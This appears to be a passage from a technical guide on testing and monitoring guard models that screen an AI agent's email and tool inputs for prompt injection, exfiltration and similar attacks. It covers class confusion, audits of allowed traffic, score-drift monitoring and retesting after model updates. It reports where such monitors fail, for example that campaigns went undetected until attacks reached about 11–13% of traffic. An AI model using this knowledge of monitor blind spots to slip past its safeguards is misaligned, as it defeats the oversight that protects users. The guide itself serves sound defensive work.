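The guard model caught 185 of 200 attacks but gave only 113 of them the right class. Each row of the table shows how the model classified one kind of attack. For example, it caught 37 of the 40 exfiltration attacks but logged 22 of them as injection. Each column shows how often a label is correct. Of the 19 attacks logged as exfiltration, 14 were exfiltration attacks, so the label is fairly reliable when it appears, but an analyst who searches the log for it will find only 14 of the 40 exfiltration attacks.

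The columns, unlike the rows, depend on the mix of attacks in the test. Of the 95 attacks logged as injection, 34 (36%) were injections. If 80% of real attacks were injections and the other four classes shared the rest equally, that figure would be about 90%.

A table like this needs one class per attack. If labels are independent, so that an attack can have several, the team should make a separate yes-or-no table for each class. An email that is both injection and exfiltration but gets only the injection label then counts as correct in the injection table and as a miss in the exfiltration table.

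A wrong class does little harm if the guard model has blocked the item and the same person handles every alert. It matters more when the class determines who responds. If an exfiltration alert goes to the injection queue, someone may delete an email without anyone checking whether customer data has already left. Misclassified malware may keep running on a machine that someone should have disconnected. A wrong class can also change the recommendation if the policy sets a different threshold for each class.

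Published results show a similar gap between detection and diagnosis. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 1,000 synthetic agent runs, about half of them unsafe. GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the unsafe runs but identified the source of the risk, from eight categories, in only 33.6%. It also flagged about 40% of the safe runs, so the recall figure overstates how well it detected risk. In one run, an attacker hid instructions in a tool's description. All four models examined in detail flagged the run, but most attributed the risk to misinformation or the user.

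GPT-5.4 identified what the agent had done wrong in only 13.5% of the unsafe runs. Human annotators agreed on this in 67.3% of cases, so unclear categories explain some of the errors, but not most. Training on the categories can help. *AgentDoG* (2026) reported in January that its specialised guard model identified the source of the risk in 82.0% of unsafe runs on ATBench. On the April release of ATBench, which is larger and has longer runs, a guard model from the same family scored 46.8%.

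### Auditing what the guard model allows

An acceptance test covers only one version of the guard model and one period of traffic, so the team needs other ways to find missed attacks after release. In *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a 2026 report for NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues quote practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on this kind of monitoring.

Lawyers have a useful way to check software that sorts documents for a lawsuit: they can review a random sample of the documents it discarded. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* calls this an elusion test. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. Relevant documents therefore probably make up between 0.06% and 0.81% of the discard pile, or 60 to 810 documents. Because the software had already found many more,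 even the high estimate means a recall of at least 83%, where recall is the share of all relevant documents that the software found.

A sample of the same size gives a much less precise estimate of recall for a mailbox, because attacks are rarer. Suppose the guard model catches 100 attacks a month and allows 99,000 emails, and an audit of 1,078 of those finds no attacks. Attacks could still make up as much as 0.36% of the allowed emails, or about 350 a month, which would mean a recall of 22%. If the team repeats the audit every month for a year without finding an attack, the upper limit falls to about 30 missed attacks a month and recall is at least 77%, provided that the traffic and the guard model haven't changed.

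Early audits are therefore better at revealing a serious failure than at confirming good recall. The team should investigate even one missed attack. It should also mix known attacks and flagged items into the sample and hide the scores, because reviewers who expect every email to be harmless may stop reading carefully.

### Watching for drift in the scores

Audits are slow, so teams also watch for sudden changes. The number of blocked items is a poor signal for this. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that attacks which slip past a guard model arrive as allowed traffic, so they don't change the block count.

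The distribution of all scores is more informative. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares recent scores with a reference sample. It is the largest difference, across all possible scores, between the shares of the two groups at or below a given score. If 95% of the reference scores but only 80% of the recent ones are below 0.10, the statistic is at least 0.15.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four classifiers and five kinds of change. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes. When it compared the latest 100 scores, detection took about 40 items on average. These changes were much larger than most operators will see, because the reference traffic was harmless and the new traffic was mostly harmful prompts. On mixed, realistic traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the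 monitor on similar traffic.

A small attack campaign hardly affects the statistic. If attacks rise from 0.1% to 0.3% of emails and nothing else changes, the statistic increases by at most 0.002. Score monitoring is therefore most useful for noticing a new kind of harmless traffic, a changed format or a software fault.

Sandoval and Topcu's experiments support this. They gradually added attacks to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3 and used the model's internal activations to estimate how many of its verdicts were wrong. Their monitor detected all 100 simulated campaigns, but typically only when attacks had reached 11.5% of the traffic. A KS monitor on the scores also detected all 100, at 13.4%. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, while their monitor raised 14. An operator without access to a guard model's internals loses little by using the KS monitor.

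An alarm shows only that something has changed, so the next step is to label a sample. In Sandoval and Topcu's procedure, reviewers label 300 items at a time to update a small correction layer on top of the guard model. The update goes live only if recall and false alarms on separate items stay within five percentage points of their earlier values. The procedure worked in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels. Recall improved in only 44 of those 79, so the guard had needed little repair after many of the alarms.

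The team should count missing scores separately. Three reasoning models that Leong tested as monitors returned no valid scores in 100 attempts because they used up their limit of 16 output tokens first. Software that replaces an empty answer with a default score hides this failure.

### When to test again

A provider can change a hosted model without telling its customers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how GPT-4 began to follow instructions differently in March 2023. No monitoring alert fired, and developers noticed the change after about a week, through forum posts. A team that uses a hosted guard model should rerun a fixed set of labelled items every week, even if the version number stays the same.

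*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for comparing two versions, which is the share of items for which the decision changes:

$$D = P\left(g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the recommendation for item $x$. Suppose an update catches 30 attacks that the old version missed but misses 30 that the old version caught. Recall stays the same, but $D$ is 3% on a set of 2,000 items, and someone can read the 60 changed items to see whether the newly missed attacks are more dangerous than the newly caught ones.

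Guard models that read another model's internal signals need particular care when that model changes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a language model's embeddings (the numbers it uses to represent text), then added slight artificial noise to them. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A real update may do more or less damage, but the result shows why average confidence can't replace a test on labelled data.

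Not every change requires the whole acceptance test.

| What changes | What to do |
|---|---|
| The guard model, its prompt or its provider's version | Repeat the full test, including calibration and thresholds |
| The agent's language model | Re-estimate how often attacks succeed, and update the costs in the policy; repeat the full test if the guard model reads the agent's internal signals |
| A tool or the format of its output | Collect new harmless outputs from that tool, plant attacks in them, and measure false alarms, recall and blocked tasks |
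| The class scheme | Relabel the test items and make new confusion tables; recalibrate the risk score if the definition of an attack has changed |
| The agent's permissions or the policy's costs | Recalculate the recommendations from the logged scores; no new labels needed |

*RADE* recommends testing each guard model update on a permanent set of items and a fresh set from changed traffic. The permanent set makes versions comparable, but developers gradually learn which items it contains and adjust the model to them. Attacks found in audits are good for the fresh set because the guard model has already missed them.
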